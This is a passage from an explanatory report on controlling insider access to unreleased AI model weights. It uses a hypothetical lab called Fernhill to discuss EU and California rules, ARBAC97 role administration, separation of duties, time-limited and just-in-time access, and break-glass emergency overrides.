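The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, who must include insiders. For weights they haven't released, they agree to authorize only the people and software that need access, to audit that access regularly, and to run background checks on employees and contractors who might obtain it. They may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. The code doesn't use Anthropic's distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders, so it's unclear how far signatories may exclude the people with the most access from the attackers they defend against.

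California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties. The law thus covers both sabotage and theft by employees, but it leaves the choice of controls to the company. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies how many people must approve reading the weights or which roles a developer must keep separate.

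They also differ on what a developer must report after a breach. A signatory to the EU code has five days to send the EU's AI Office a first report on a serious security breach, including one in which someone copies the weights. SB 53 counts unauthorized access to weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. Suppose a Fernhill engineer secretly sold checkpoint 60 to a competitor. If Fernhill had signed the EU code, it would have to tell the AI Office, but it might have no duty under that provision of SB 53 to tell California.

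Publishing more detail is risky because a full role table would show attackers whose accounts to target. RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly disclose all their security arrangements, but warns against leaving security entirely to them, since one security team's unusual view of the risks could have consequences far beyond the company. Companies could instead report confidentially to a regulator. SB 53 already has a channel for this, through which large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

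A state could use the same channel to ask about access to weights. The most useful figures would be brief and hard to misrepresent: how many people can request the weights, how many can approve a request, how many exceptions to two-party authorization are in force, and when someone last reviewed the list. Fernhill could produce them in an afternoon using the standard's review functions and its own record of exceptions. A regulator that received these figures every year would notice if the number of people who can request the weights had grown from 8 to 28.

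## Who may grant access, and who checks the people who grant it?

A list of everyone who can request Fernhill's weights does not include the people who can add names to it. A Security Administrator could make one friend a Training Engineer and another a Release Approver, and the two friends could then read the weights together. Anyone who can assign roles therefore has indirect access to everything those roles permit, and anyone who can appoint a Security Administrator has the same access, one step less directly.

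The NIST standard defines commands for assigning users, granting permissions, linking roles and creating or deleting SSD constraints, but it doesn't specify who may run them. NIST's implementation had an administration tool that allowed or rejected each change. In *Administrative Scope*, Crampton and Loizou class this approach as centralized and not role-based. A central team can manage access this way at a small company, but Fernhill makes 432 project assignments a year and would like its research and release teams to handle some of their own.

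### Assignment rules in ARBAC97

The best-known scheme for sharing out this work comes from Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer (1999), in *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles*. They had in mind companies with up to thousands of roles and hundreds of thousands of users, where no small team could keep up. Their model, ARBAC97, uses administrative roles to control changes to regular roles. It has three parts:

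- URA97 controls who may add users to roles and remove them.
- PRA97 does the same for permissions.
- RRA97 controls who may create and delete roles and change the links between them.

A rule for adding users has three fields:

can_assign(administrative role, prerequisite, range)

Members of the administrative role may add a user to any role in the range, provided the user's current roles satisfy the prerequisite. Suppose Fernhill creates a Research Administrator role with this rule:

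can_assign(Research Administrator, Researcher, (Training Engineer, top))

The range covers every role senior to the general Training Engineer role. At Fernhill, these are the twelve project versions of that role. The round brackets exclude the end points, and Sandhu and colleagues suggest the symbol "top" for hierarchies without a single most senior role. A Research Administrator can now add any Researcher to project 4's training team, but can't add someone from the finance department or make anyone an Infrastructure Operator. When a thirteenth project starts, the range automatically includes its version of the role. It would also include any sensitive role that someone later placed above Training Engineer, so ranges need checking whenever the hierarchy changes.

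Prerequisites can combine roles with "and", "or" and "not". Suppose the rule for assigning Training Engineer requires that the person not be a Release Approver, and the rule for assigning Release Approver requires that the person not be a Training Engineer. Administrators who use those rules can't give one person both roles. An administrator with a looser rule still can, whereas a static separation of duty (SSD) constraint applies to every administrator.

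The system checks a prerequisite only at the moment of assignment. If Priya later stops being a Researcher, she remains a Training Engineer. Sandhu and colleagues chose this deliberately, partly so that people could leave a department gradually. They suggest a "frozen" role for someone in transition, which blocks new assignments. Fernhill could put Priya in such a role when she changes teams and require ¬Frozen in every assignment rule. That would help with the old roles people keep after a move, because Priya couldn't start her new job until somebody had reviewed her old access and lifted the freeze.

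### Removing people and permissions

A removal rule, can_revoke, specifies an administrative role and a range of roles but has no prerequisite. Administrators in that role can remove users from any role in the range, regardless of who assigned them. An administrator's past assignments remain in effect after that administrator leaves.

Revocation can be weak or strong. Suppose Priya trains models for projects 4 and 9, and an administrator responsible only for project 4 tries to remove her from the general Training Engineer role. Weak revocation cancels only direct membership, so it has no effect here, because Priya has the general role through its project versions. Strong revocation also removes her from every role senior to the general one, but only if all of those removals are within the administrator's range. Her project 9 role is outside that range, so the whole operation fails and she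 keeps both project roles.

Sandhu and colleagues also allow a variant that removes whatever access it can. Fernhill should choose that variant, because an administrator who suspects theft would rather cut off part of someone's access immediately than none.

For permissions, the prerequisite concerns which roles already have the permission. Fernhill could have used this to prevent the change that let Dana release a model alone, when an administrator gave Training Engineers the permissions to record tests and sign releases:

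can_assignp(Research Administrator, ¬Evaluator ∧ ¬Release Approver, [Training Engineer, Training Engineer])

This rule lets the administrator add a permission to Training Engineer only if neither Evaluator nor Release Approver has it. But an administrator who can also revoke permissions could get around the rule by taking the signing permission away from Release Approver, adding it to Training Engineer, and then giving it back to Release Approver. To prevent this, the rule for Release Approver must block any permission that Training Engineer already has.

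### Changing the hierarchy without side effects

Links between roles are harder to delegate because they can affect people outside an administrator's area. Suppose project 4 has Data Engineer and Training Engineer roles, and a Data Manager role elsewhere in the company inherits from Data Engineer. The project's administrator makes Data Engineer senior to Training Engineer so that the data team can see how its data performs. The Data Manager now inherits Training Engineer's access to checkpoints, although the administrator changed only one link inside the project.

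ARBAC97 prevents this by letting administrators control only "encapsulated" ranges, in which every role has the same relationship to the roles outside. Links from outside may attach only to the ends of the range, so ARBAC97 would have blocked the Data Manager's link to Data Engineer.

Crampton and Loizou found that too restrictive and proposed "administrative scope" in 2003. A role *s* is in the scope of role *a* if *a* ⪰ *s* and every role senior to *s* is either senior or junior to *a*. This means every path upward from *s* passes through *a*. Here *a* could be a Project Lead role above both engineering roles. The Data Manager's link succeeds, but it creates a path upward from Data Engineer that bypasses the Project Lead. Data Engineer is then no longer in the Project Lead's scope, and only someone higher up can change its links.

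In the simplest version, administrators are senior roles in the ordinary hierarchy and inherit the access they administer. Fernhill has taken steps to avoid this for model weights. A fuller version adds a separate relation that records which administrative role controls which part of the hierarchy, so a person can assign a role without having its permissions. Crampton and Loizou tested 13 changes to a sample hierarchy. ARBAC97 allowed two of them, and their own model allowed 11. They chose the changes themselves, so the comparison shows how strict ARBAC97 is but not how often its limits would affect a real company.

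Their model has no "not" prerequisites and leaves separation of duty to other constraints, which suits Fernhill, since Fernhill already uses SSD. But Fernhill's hierarchy is shallow and rarely changes, so the simplest policy is to let only the central security team change it and to delegate only user assignments.

### Two harmless rules

Delegated assignments can also go wrong. Suppose the release team gets its own Release Administrator, and Fernhill creates a Release Reader role that can read draft safety reports and do nothing else. Two rules cover it:

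- can_assign(Research Administrator, Researcher, {Release Reader})
- can_assign(Release Administrator, Release Reader, {Release Approver})

The first rule seems harmless because it only lets Researchers read reports. The second seems sensible too, since people who have followed several releases make good approvers. Then Sam joins Fernhill as a Researcher:

1. On Monday, the Research Administrator makes all the new Researchers Release Readers, to show them how releases work.
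2. On Tuesday, the Release Administrator is short of approvers, assumes that Release Readers are experienced, and makes Sam a Release Approver.

In his first week, Sam can sign releases and approve requests to read raw weights. Neither administrator could have given him this access alone, and neither broke a rule or meant harm. Li and Tripunitara give a similar example in *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control*, where a part-time engineer can become a project lead once a human-resources administrator has made her full-time.

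Fernhill's two SSD constraints don't stop Sam, because neither includes Researcher or Release Reader. Adding the constraint ({Researcher, Release Approver}, 2) would block the second step, but only while Sam remains a Researcher. If the Research Administrator can remove him from that role, he would still be a Release Reader afterward, and the path would take three steps instead of two.

A stronger remedy is to require something that neither administrator can grant. Fernhill creates a Vetted role without permissions, which only a Security Administrator may assign, after a background check. The second rule becomes:

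can_assign(Release Administrator, Release Reader ∧ Vetted, {Release Approver})

The two administrators can no longer promote Sam by themselves, however many steps they take. *The ARBAC99 Model for Administration of Roles* (Sandhu and Munawer, 1999) presents a successor to ARBAC97 that offers another remedy. An administrator can make a membership "immobile", so that it gives the user the role's permissions but doesn't count toward prerequisites for other roles. If the new Researchers' memberships in Release Reader were immobile, the second step would fail.

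Fernhill should also add both new administrative roles to its SSD constraints. Otherwise, a Release Administrator who is also a vetted Release Reader could make herself a Release Approver.

### Can this person ever get this role?

Sam's case is an example of what researchers call the safety question: can a particular user ever reach a particular role, given everyone's current roles and the rules for changing them? The analysis assumes that trusted users, listed by the person asking, won't make any changes. Here, they are the Security Administrators. The answer is yes under the original rules, but no once the second rule requires Vetted.

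In general the question is very hard. In *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, Jha, Li and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-complete for URA97 with SSD constraints. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, however long the calculation takes. It includes every problem in NP and coNP. In *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues obtained the same result for ARBAC policies and connected the problem to planning in AI, where a program looks for a series of actions that reaches a goal.

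The difficulty depends on which features the rules use, as Jha and colleagues found:

| Features of the rules | Difficulty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisites and removals, with "not" conditions or SSD | PSPACE-complete | Reaching a role may take an exponentially long series of additions and removals |
| The same, but without removals | NP-complete | A user can gain each role only once, but one role may block another |
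| No "not" conditions and no SSD | Polynomial time | Gaining a role never blocks another, so the program adds roles until nothing changes |
| No prerequisites | Polynomial time | The program removes every role it can, then tries to add the one in question |

Li and Tripunitara studied rules like those in the third row and found that the difficulty of answering a question also depends on its form. A program can quickly answer questions about named people, such as whether Sam can become a Release Approver. Checking whether every Release Approver will always be Vetted requires comparing two groups whose members can change, and that problem is coNP-complete.

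Fernhill is in the hardest row because it uses removals, "not" conditions and SSD, but it is small. Not counting the project versions, it has eight regular roles: six of the original seven (all but Security Administrator), plus Release Reader and Vetted. Sam can have at most 2⁸ = 256 combinations of these roles, which a program can try in an instant.

To check larger systems, Jha and colleagues first discarded every rule that couldn't affect the answer. In one randomly generated test with 100 roles and 250 rules, only 20 rules remained, and a standard model checker (a program that searches a system's possible states) finished in under a second. Without that step, it hadn't finished after 30 minutes. Another test had only 25 roles, but 57 of its 79 rules remained and it took 73 seconds. *MOHAWK* (Jayaraman, Tripunitara and colleagues, 2013) describes an open-source tool that also prints the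 series of changes that leads to a violation. At Fernhill it would list the two steps that promoted Sam, which is much more useful than just "yes". *Cree* (Shahen, Niu and Tripunitara) extended such checks to roles with time limits.

The calculation for Sam is easy partly because the rules can't create new administrators. If they could, the program would have to track every employee's roles, since any colleague might become an administrator and then promote Sam. With 300 employees and eleven roles, including the three administrative ones, there are up to 2³³⁰⁰ combinations of role assignments. In *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control without Separate Administration*, Yang, Gofman and colleagues tried an earlier program on a university with 150 users, and it failed to finish four of eight queries within six hours. Their own methods cut the time considerably, but Fernhill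 can avoid the problem by never delegating the power to appoint administrators.

Li and Tripunitara recommend running the analysis before any trusted administrator changes the rules, and making the change only if the answers remain acceptable. They add that no analysis can completely remove the need to trust people. Fernhill can use it to see exactly whom it is trusting, which in Sam's case is the Security Administrators.

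### Who controls the top administrators?

Fernhill could create a second level of administrators to control the Security Administrators, but it would then need a third level to control the second. Sandhu and colleagues considered these extra levels unnecessary and put a chief security officer at the top, who can make any change. ARBAC97 doesn't control changes to SSD constraints either, so the same officer could delete a constraint, assign a forbidden combination of roles, and then restore the constraint. Crampton and Loizou's model can apply the same rules to appointing administrators as to assigning any other role, but someone must still be at the top of the hierarchy.

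A chain of people checking other people is safer if it ends with several who check each other than with one whom nobody checks. One way to do this is to require two people for each change in access. A bank described by Jha and colleagues does so through two ordinary rules. Nobody may be both a loan officer and a cashier, and a different administrator controls each role. Moving someone from one job to the other therefore takes two administrators, one to remove the old role and one to add the new one.

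That arrangement wouldn't have stopped Sam, who had no exclusive role to give up. Fernhill already needs a second person to confirm new accounts and role assignments, and for sensitive roles that person should come from outside the security team. The same requirement must apply to changes to SSD constraints and to the confirmation setting itself. Otherwise, one administrator could turn off confirmation and then make the other changes alone.

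Fernhill can also keep its access policy as code. The role table, assignment rules and membership lists go into text files, and software applies them to the company's systems. Anyone who wants a change edits a file and gives a reason, and the software applies the edit only after a reviewer approves it. The files then provide the record of approvals that access reviews need.

Review alone could still miss Sam's path, because the two rules might be proposed months apart and each would look reasonable to its reviewer. Gofman, Luo and colleagues built the analysis tool in *RBAC-PAT* because changes by different administrators can interact in ways that are hard to see by reading the policy. Fernhill should run a checker on every proposed edit, with a fixed list of questions such as whether a new Researcher can become a Release Approver without involving a Security Administrator.

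The account that applies the files can assign any role, so it becomes the most valuable account in the company. Someone who steals its credentials can change the directory directly without changing the files. A separate program, run by the Auditors, should compare the directory with the files every hour and report any difference.

### Separating access from audit

Such checks work only if administrators can't alter the evidence. Fernhill already follows AC-5, NIST's control on separation of duties, in keeping the Security Administrator and Auditor roles apart. The control also requires an organization to document which duties it separates, and its accompanying discussion warns that violations can span several systems. At Fernhill, a Security Administrator with no audit role in the directory might still have the administrator password for the log server, and SSD wouldn't detect it.

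Fernhill should send each log entry immediately to a separate system whose accounts the Security Administrators don't control. An administrator might still block the entries, so the Auditors need an alert when they stop arriving.

The Security Administrators also shouldn't choose who audits them. If they controlled the Auditor role, they could appoint a friend or remove anyone who asked awkward questions. Fernhill can leave Auditor out of all their can_assign and can_revoke ranges and let the board's audit committee appoint Auditors. Resetting an Auditor's password needs the same protection, because an administrator who can reset it alone can log in as the Auditor.

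An outside reviewer can check for problems that everyone inside has a reason to overlook. Once a year, the reviewer could pick thirty role assignments at random and ask for the approval behind each one, then compare the list of current administrators with the people who are supposed to be administrators. The reviewer should report to the board, because one hired and paid by the head of security has a reason to be lenient. A yearly review might still discover a theft eleven months late.

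### When an executive orders an exception

An executive may have no role in the access system and still be able to get around it. Suppose a vice president wants a favored engineer to have raw weights before a demonstration. The vice president tells a Security Administrator to assign the engineer the Training Engineer role, and tells a Release Approver to approve the engineer's request. If both obey, no constraint is violated, because two different people each performed a permitted step.

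Fernhill can't stop executives from ordering exceptions, but it can make those orders visible. Every exception should go through the same files and two-person approval as any other change, under the name of the executive who asked for it. The audit committee should automatically receive a copy. Some executives will drop a request when they learn the board will see it. An outage may justify a faster procedure, agreed in advance, but a demonstration doesn't.

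The safety analysis can also help here if Fernhill changes who counts as trusted. Fernhill should assume that everyone who reports to the vice president will do as they are told, remove all of them from the list of trusted users rather than just one administrator, and run the analysis again to see whether Sam can become a Release Approver. If Sam can, two administrators provide little more protection against that executive than one would. At least one person whose approval is needed should then report to somebody the executive can't dismiss. For the chief executive, that can only be the board, and if the chief executive controls the board, only outsiders such as a regulator can provide the check.

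## How can a role be limited by time and circumstance?

A role assignment at Fernhill lasts until somebody removes it, however carefully two people approved it. The ANSI standard's command for assigning a role takes a user and a role, but no end date. The standard separates holding a role from activating it, so Priya can leave Training Engineer inactive while she records test results. But she can also activate it at 3 a.m. from a borrowed laptop, because the NIST model does not consider the time or a user's location, device or purpose.

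Researchers were already adding such conditions by 2001, and products now offer many of them under the name just-in-time access.

### Roles that open and close

Temporal RBAC gives each role a timetable. Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari, in *TRBAC*, start from the example of part-time staff who may work only from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. on working days. In their model a role is either enabled, so that its members may activate it, or disabled, so that nobody may. Two kinds of rules change its state:

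- A periodic event enables or disables a role at set times, such as every night.
- A trigger enables or disables a role when another role changes state, either immediately or after a delay.

In one hospital example, enabling the night doctor's role also enables the night nurse's. The trainee nurse's role is enabled two hours after the day nurse's, because the day nurses are at first too busy with urgent work to look after trainees.

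Rules can conflict, so each has a priority, and the system applies the one with the higher priority. If two rules with equal priority try to enable and disable the same role, the system disables it, because wrongly disabling a role is safer than wrongly enabling it. Security officers can also intervene directly, and their requests have the highest priority by default. They can disable a role for everyone or only for one trainee who has done something dangerous. But Fernhill's Security Administrator could also use this power to enable a role at midnight, so a timetable restrains engineers much more than administrators.

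Triggers can also contradict each other. Suppose that enabling role A disables role B, enabling B disables A, and both are due to be enabled at 9 a.m. If either trigger fires, it blocks the event that would have fired the other, so the rules don't determine which role ends up enabled. Bertino and colleagues therefore draw a graph of which events cause or block which others, and reject any set of triggers whose graph has a loop that includes a blocking link. The check takes time proportional to at most the square of the number of rules. It also rejects some harmless sets, but an exact check would be NP-hard.

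### Limits on assignment and activation

Temporal RBAC controls when a role is enabled, but not on which days each person holds it or how long anyone uses it. *A Generalized Temporal Role-Based Access Control Model* (Joshi, Bertino and colleagues, 2005) adds both controls. In this model, a role can be disabled, enabled, or active (in use by at least one person). Timetables can apply to enabling a role, assigning users to it, and assigning permissions to it. A person can activate a role only when it is enabled and their own assignment is in effect.

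Activation has no timetable of its own, because users decide when to ask for a role. It has limits instead, which can apply to the whole role or to one person:

- the length of a single activation;
- the total active time in a period;
- the number of activations in a period;
- the number of activations at the same moment.

*Generalized Temporal Role Based Access Control Model (GTRBAC) Part I* (Joshi, Bertino and colleagues, 2001) uses a video library to illustrate limits on a role's total active time and on the length of each activation. All viewers together get 600 hours a week, each viewer gets six, and one activation lasts at most two hours. A customer who buys ten hours a week must therefore activate the role at least five times to use them all.

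The report also gives an example of timed permissions. Students in an online course can open a homework assignment for a limited period, and they can see the solutions once the assignment is no longer available. Fernhill could similarly let Training Engineers read an old safety test once the Evaluators have stopped using it.

Triggers can also respond to a role's activation. In the 2005 paper's hospital, the trainee's role opens for two hours, starting ten minutes after a nurse called Elizabeth activates hers. The trigger doesn't respond to her leaving, so the trainee could keep using the role after she logged out, although Joshi and colleagues conclude that the trainee has access only if Elizabeth is present. If Fernhill wanted a supervisor present while someone handled weights, it would need a second trigger that closes the role when the supervisor leaves.

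### A rule for reading raw weights

Raw reads suit these limits because Training Engineers rarely need them. Suppose Fernhill moves the permission to request raw weights from Training Engineer to a new role, Weights Reader. All ten of its Training Engineers now hold the new role. Fernhill also copies its first SSD constraint, with Weights Reader in place of Training Engineer, so that nobody can both request and approve raw reads.

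In ordinary words, the rule is that during 2027 Weights Readers may use the role on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., for at most four hours at a time and eight hours a week each. The notation first needs an expression for the working hours:

P = all·Weeks + {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}·Days + 10·Hours ▷ 9·Hours

This takes the first five days of every week, starts at the tenth hour of each day, which begins at 9 a.m., and continues for nine hours. If *I* is the interval [1/1/2027, 12/31/2027] and H stands for high priority, the rule has three parts:

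(I, P, H:enable WeightsReader)

(4 hours, activeR_max WeightsReader)

(I, all·Weeks, 80 hours, 8 hours, activeR_total WeightsReader)

The first part makes the role available during working hours, and the second limits each activation. The third allows a combined total of 80 hours a week, with a default limit of eight hours per person.

Suppose Priya has used two of her eight hours by Friday and activates the role at 3 p.m. She has six hours left and the limit for one activation is four, but the role closes at 6 p.m., which ends her activation after three hours. The NIST standard is looser here, since it lets a product leave a session running after an administrator takes the role away.

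### Place, device and purpose

Circumstances other than time might also limit a role. In *Securing Context-Aware Applications Using Environment Roles*, Covington, Long and colleagues (2001) wanted rules for a house full of sensors, such as one that lets children use the intercom only on weekdays and only from the kitchen. They treated each condition as a role that is active when the condition holds, so "weekday" and "in the kitchen" become environment roles alongside the ordinary role "child".

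In their model, a permission belongs to an ordinary role together with a set of environment roles. If *E* is that set, the system grants permission *p* to someone using role *r* when

(p, r, E) ∈ PA, r is active for the user, and E ⊆ active environment roles

For raw reads from store 3, Fernhill could use

E = {inspection room, managed device, open ticket}

Priya would then need to be in the room with the isolated machine, use a computer that Fernhill manages, and have a ticket that describes the problem.

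Conditions can change during a session. Checking all of them at every request takes a lot of computation, so Covington and colleagues suggest giving an environment role a lifetime. If "business hours" becomes active at 1 p.m., it can last four hours without another check. Location is less predictable, and the system must withdraw a location-based role as soon as the person leaves.

These limits depend on the sensors. Covington and colleagues require sensors to authenticate themselves, as users do, and to protect their readings. A report from an engineer's own laptop that it is in the inspection room is very weak evidence. A card reader on the door and a machine fixed to the desk would provide better evidence.

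Restricting a role by purpose is harder, because the system cannot determine why Priya wants a checkpoint. It can check that a ticket exists, that somebody else opened it, and that it names checkpoint 58, but a dishonest engineer with a real fault to investigate would pass all three checks.

*GEO-RBAC* (Damiani, Bertino and colleagues, 2007) gives roles a geographic boundary, for organizations spread over many places. A doctor might be able to open a patient's record only inside their own department. The system converts a physical position, such as satellite coordinates, into a logical one, such as a road or a town, and the level of detail can depend on the role. Damiani and colleagues consider environment roles too general to handle relationships between places. That limitation matters for a hospital group, but Fernhill has only one room to protect and can manage with a single environment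 role.

The term "enabled" has different meanings in different models, which matters when comparing products. In the generalized temporal model, a role must be enabled before a user can activate it. In GEO-RBAC, the user activates the role first, and it becomes enabled when the user is inside the role's geographic boundary.

### Just-in-time access

Just-in-time access combines several of these ideas with a request. At Fernhill it could work as follows:

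1. The Security Administrator makes Priya eligible for Weights Reader until March 31. She can't read anything yet.
2. When checkpoint 58 fails to load, Priya asks to activate the role for two hours, cites the ticket and confirms her identity with a security key.
3. Omar, a Release Approver, reads the request and approves it.
4. The system activates the role, and the store lets her read checkpoint 58.
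5. After two hours the activation ends. Priya is still eligible and can ask again.

Anthropic's procedure for weights has a similar request, approval and expiry. Most of the parts have a counterpart in the older models:

| Part | Counterpart in the older models | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility with an end date | User assignment with a timetable | Little besides the name |
| Chosen duration | Limit on the length of an activation | The user can ask for less than the maximum |
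| Reason or ticket | An environment role could check for a ticket | A person reads the reason |
| Approval | None for activation | The user no longer decides alone |
| Expiry | End of an activation at its limit | Little |

Requiring approval changes the most, because under the NIST model and both temporal models, someone who holds an open role can activate it at will, within any limits such as DSD. When activation needs approval, being eligible for a role is like meeting the prerequisite in an ARBAC97 assignment rule, and Omar, the approver, is like an administrator who may assign one role for a few hours. Fernhill should therefore include approvers when it analyzes who could help Sam, the new Researcher, gain access to the weights.

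Eligibility can also weaken SSD. If a product checks only active roles, it might allow Priya to be eligible for both Weights Reader and Release Approver. She could then activate one after the other, which is also the weakness of DSD. SSD checks and access reviews must therefore count everyone who is eligible. A report of active Weights Readers at midnight would list nobody, even if ten people could ask for access the next morning.

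End dates are especially useful for outsiders' roles. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists "access persistence" among seven security risks of letting independent evaluators test models. If Fernhill hires a testing firm for two weeks, the firm's eligibility can end automatically on the last day.

Some organizations now require just-in-time access. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Privileged User Access Security Standard* (2026), which applies to the department's own systems and its suppliers, requires just-in-time access to replace permanent administrative access wherever technically feasible. Its scope includes access to modify training data or model weights, but it doesn't specifically mention reading weights, the operation Fernhill most needs to cover.

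### One product's version

Microsoft sells just-in-time access as Privileged Identity Management, part of its Entra identity service. Microsoft's *Assign eligibility for a group in Privileged Identity Management* distinguishes an active assignment, which a person can use immediately, from an eligible one, which the person must activate first. Either type can be permanent or have start and end dates.

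To activate a role, the user gives a reason and chooses a duration, up to a maximum set by the administrator. The administrator can also require multifactor authentication, a ticket number or approval by named people. Microsoft leaves these choices to the customer, so a company can use the service and still let people activate powerful roles without approval. One part of *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026), a series by the consultancy Compass Security, covers weak configuration of this service.

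The product is simpler than the generalized temporal model in at least one way. According to Microsoft, every assignment to a role follows that role's settings. The video library could give customers in the same role different time limits, but Fernhill would need a second role to give contractors one hour and employees four. Microsoft lists a setting for the maximum length of each activation but none for a weekly total, so Fernhill might have to enforce its eight-hour weekly limit by checking the logs separately.

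### What the hours measure

A week has 168 hours. If ten people have permanent access to raw weights, they hold

10 × 168 = 1,680 person-hours of access a week

If each of them instead activates the role twice a week for four hours, they hold

10 × 2 × 4 = 80 person-hours

That is a reduction of about 95%, so someone who takes over a random account at a random moment is 21 times less likely to find the access switched on.

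However, the risk of theft doesn't fall by the same factor. An attacker who stays in Priya's account all week will be present for both of her activations. If the product lets users approve their own activations, and the attacker has everything Priya needs to log in, the attacker can activate the role at any hour it is open. Fernhill gets the full benefit only if activation requires something the attacker lacks, such as a physical key or Omar's agreement.

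The calculation means even less for a dishonest engineer, who can choose when to steal. Copying a 1 TB checkpoint over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes, so a four-hour activation is long enough to copy it 18 times. The engineer keeps the copy after the activation expires, so Fernhill still needs its isolated machine and output limits.

### Jobs that outlast the grant

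A six-week training run lasts 1,008 hours, or 252 four-hour role activations. Training a large model would be impractical if the run stopped whenever an engineer's activation expired. But if a job kept every permission of the role that started it, an engineer could launch one just before the activation expired and use it to read checkpoints for weeks.

Fernhill's jobs avoid both problems because the system renews their narrow credentials for as long as Priya holds the Training Engineer role, even when it isn't active. The renewals should also have a final date, which a second engineer approves during code review. If a run needs another week, Priya can ask for an extension.

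The exposure figures should include these jobs too. Three continuous runs have 3 × 168 = 504 hours of access a week, more than six times the 80 hours that people have, so a company that reports only the 80 hours leaves out most of its access. An hour of a job's access is less dangerous than an hour of Priya's, because each job can read only the checkpoint it needs.

### When approval becomes a habit

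If ten people each activate the role twice a week, the Release Approvers receive 20 requests a week. Shortening each activation to one hour without reducing the total hours would raise that to 80. Each of the three approvers would then decide about five requests every working day, nearly all of them legitimate, and Omar would probably stop reading the reasons carefully. Microsoft lets approvers accept requests in bulk, which saves time but makes it easy to approve one without looking at it.

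Shorter grants therefore reduce exposure, but they also mean approvers give each request less attention. Fernhill can reduce the number of requests by fixing whatever makes engineers open raw files so often, perhaps by adding a diagnostic tool to the internal service. It can also let people activate harmless roles, such as one that only reads loss curves, by giving a reason instead of waiting for approval.

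The Auditors can test whether approvers still catch faulty requests. Twice a month they could submit a request with an obvious fault, such as a ticket for checkpoint 58 attached to a request for checkpoint 60, and record who approves it. If the approvers accept half of these, requiring a second person adds little protection, even if the access lasts only a few hours.

People can accumulate eligibility as easily as they once accumulated roles, so it needs the same attention. DWP's standard requires privileged accounts to be suspended after four weeks without use, and all of them to be reviewed every 90 days. Fernhill could apply the four-week rule to eligibility as well. An engineer who hasn't opened a raw checkpoint in a month probably doesn't need to stay eligible to request one, and can reapply when a file breaks. Reapplying would be too slow if a production system failed overnight, so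 emergency activation needs separate rules.

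## When may someone override the rules in an emergency?

Suppose Priya is the only Training Engineer on project 4, and its training run crashes at 2 a.m. while she is on a plane. Dana, the Infrastructure Operator on duty, knows how to restart it, but her role doesn't let her start training jobs. The machines will sit idle until morning, even though every access rule is working as intended. If Fernhill let anyone who declares an emergency ignore the rules, a thief could get access by declaring one. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, compare too little access to a denial of service against people trying to do their jobs, and warn that too much makes breaches more likely.

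The usual compromise is break-glass access, named after fire alarms behind a glass cover. It lets people override the normal rules, but the system records each override and someone reviews it afterwards. Designs differ in who may override the rules and what the system requires first.

### Acting first and undoing it later

Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, describes an office worker who comes in early to meet a deadline and finds that someone has changed the printer's configuration. The worker could fix it but lacks permission, and the system administrator isn't around. Povey calls actions that exceed the user's normal privileges but may be reasonable "questionable", unlike "dangerous" actions, which the system always refuses. An "optimistic" system grants questionable actions immediately, and an administrator judges them later.

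The administrator decides in advance who may use each of these operations, and those people can then act without waiting for approval. The system checks the person's identity and records in an append-only log everything needed to reconstruct and reverse the action. It refuses any operation that nobody has certified as reversible. If the administrator later finds the action unjustified, they can undo it, warn or punish the user, or withdraw the privilege.

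Povey considered this too risky for accounting, because of fraud, but suggested it for urgent, collaborative work such as health care. But health care is a weaker fit than Povey's suggestion implies, because nobody can undo a nurse's reading of a neighbor's diagnosis. Fernhill can also ask whether its own operations can be undone. An engineer can undo Dana's restart by discarding the new files the job writes, but reading raw weights fails this test because the reader may have kept a copy.

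### A third answer besides grant and deny

Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues (2009), in *How to securely break into RBAC*, built overrides into the NIST model. The standard's CheckAccess function can only grant or deny a request. Their version has a third answer, BTG ("break the glass"), which means that the user may override the refusal. Ferreira (2010), in *Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems*, writes the function as

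CheckBTGAccess: SESSIONS × OPS × OBS → {grant, deny, BTG} × 2^OBLGS

*OBLGS* is the set of obligations, which are things the system must do along with its answer, such as emailing a manager. The last term means that any combination of obligations can accompany the answer. With an emergency rule for restarts, Dana's night would go like this:

1. Dana asks to start a job for project 4. No ordinary rule allows it, but the emergency rule does, so the system answers BTG.
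2. The application warns her that she is about to exceed her normal access and asks for a reason.
3. Dana confirms. The system sets a variable to show that the glass is broken, logs the event and alerts a manager.
4. She repeats her request, and the system grants it.
5. After 30 minutes the system resets the variable, and she would have to break the glass again.
6. The manager reads her reason and decides whether it was good enough.

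Whoever writes the policy decides how much access one override grants. The variable can cover a single operation on a single object, or everything that any emergency rule allows on that object. Ferreira compares the broader kind to a hotel fire door, which lets everyone through once one person has broken the glass. In the formal model, even a narrow variable applies to everyone in a role, so Dana's override would also let every other Infrastructure Operator start jobs on project 4. Ferreira's prototype kept a separate variable for each user, and Fernhill should do the same.

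### Emergency levels

Under Ferreira's model, Dana decides for herself that there is an emergency. In *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, Brucker and Petritsch (2009) separate that decision from the use of emergency permissions. A company writes its regular policy and a set of emergency levels, each of which allows everything the regular policy does and more. A level has no effect until someone activates it, and another policy specifies who may do so. At Fernhill, Ines, the Security Administrator on duty, could activate a "night failure" level, and Dana could then use it.

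The system checks each request against the regular policy first, then against the active levels, starting with those closest to the regular policy. It applies the first one that allows the request, along with that level's obligations. A small departure from the rules can therefore require only a log entry, while a larger one can also require a written reason. If the system can't carry out an obligation, perhaps because the log is unavailable, it refuses access.

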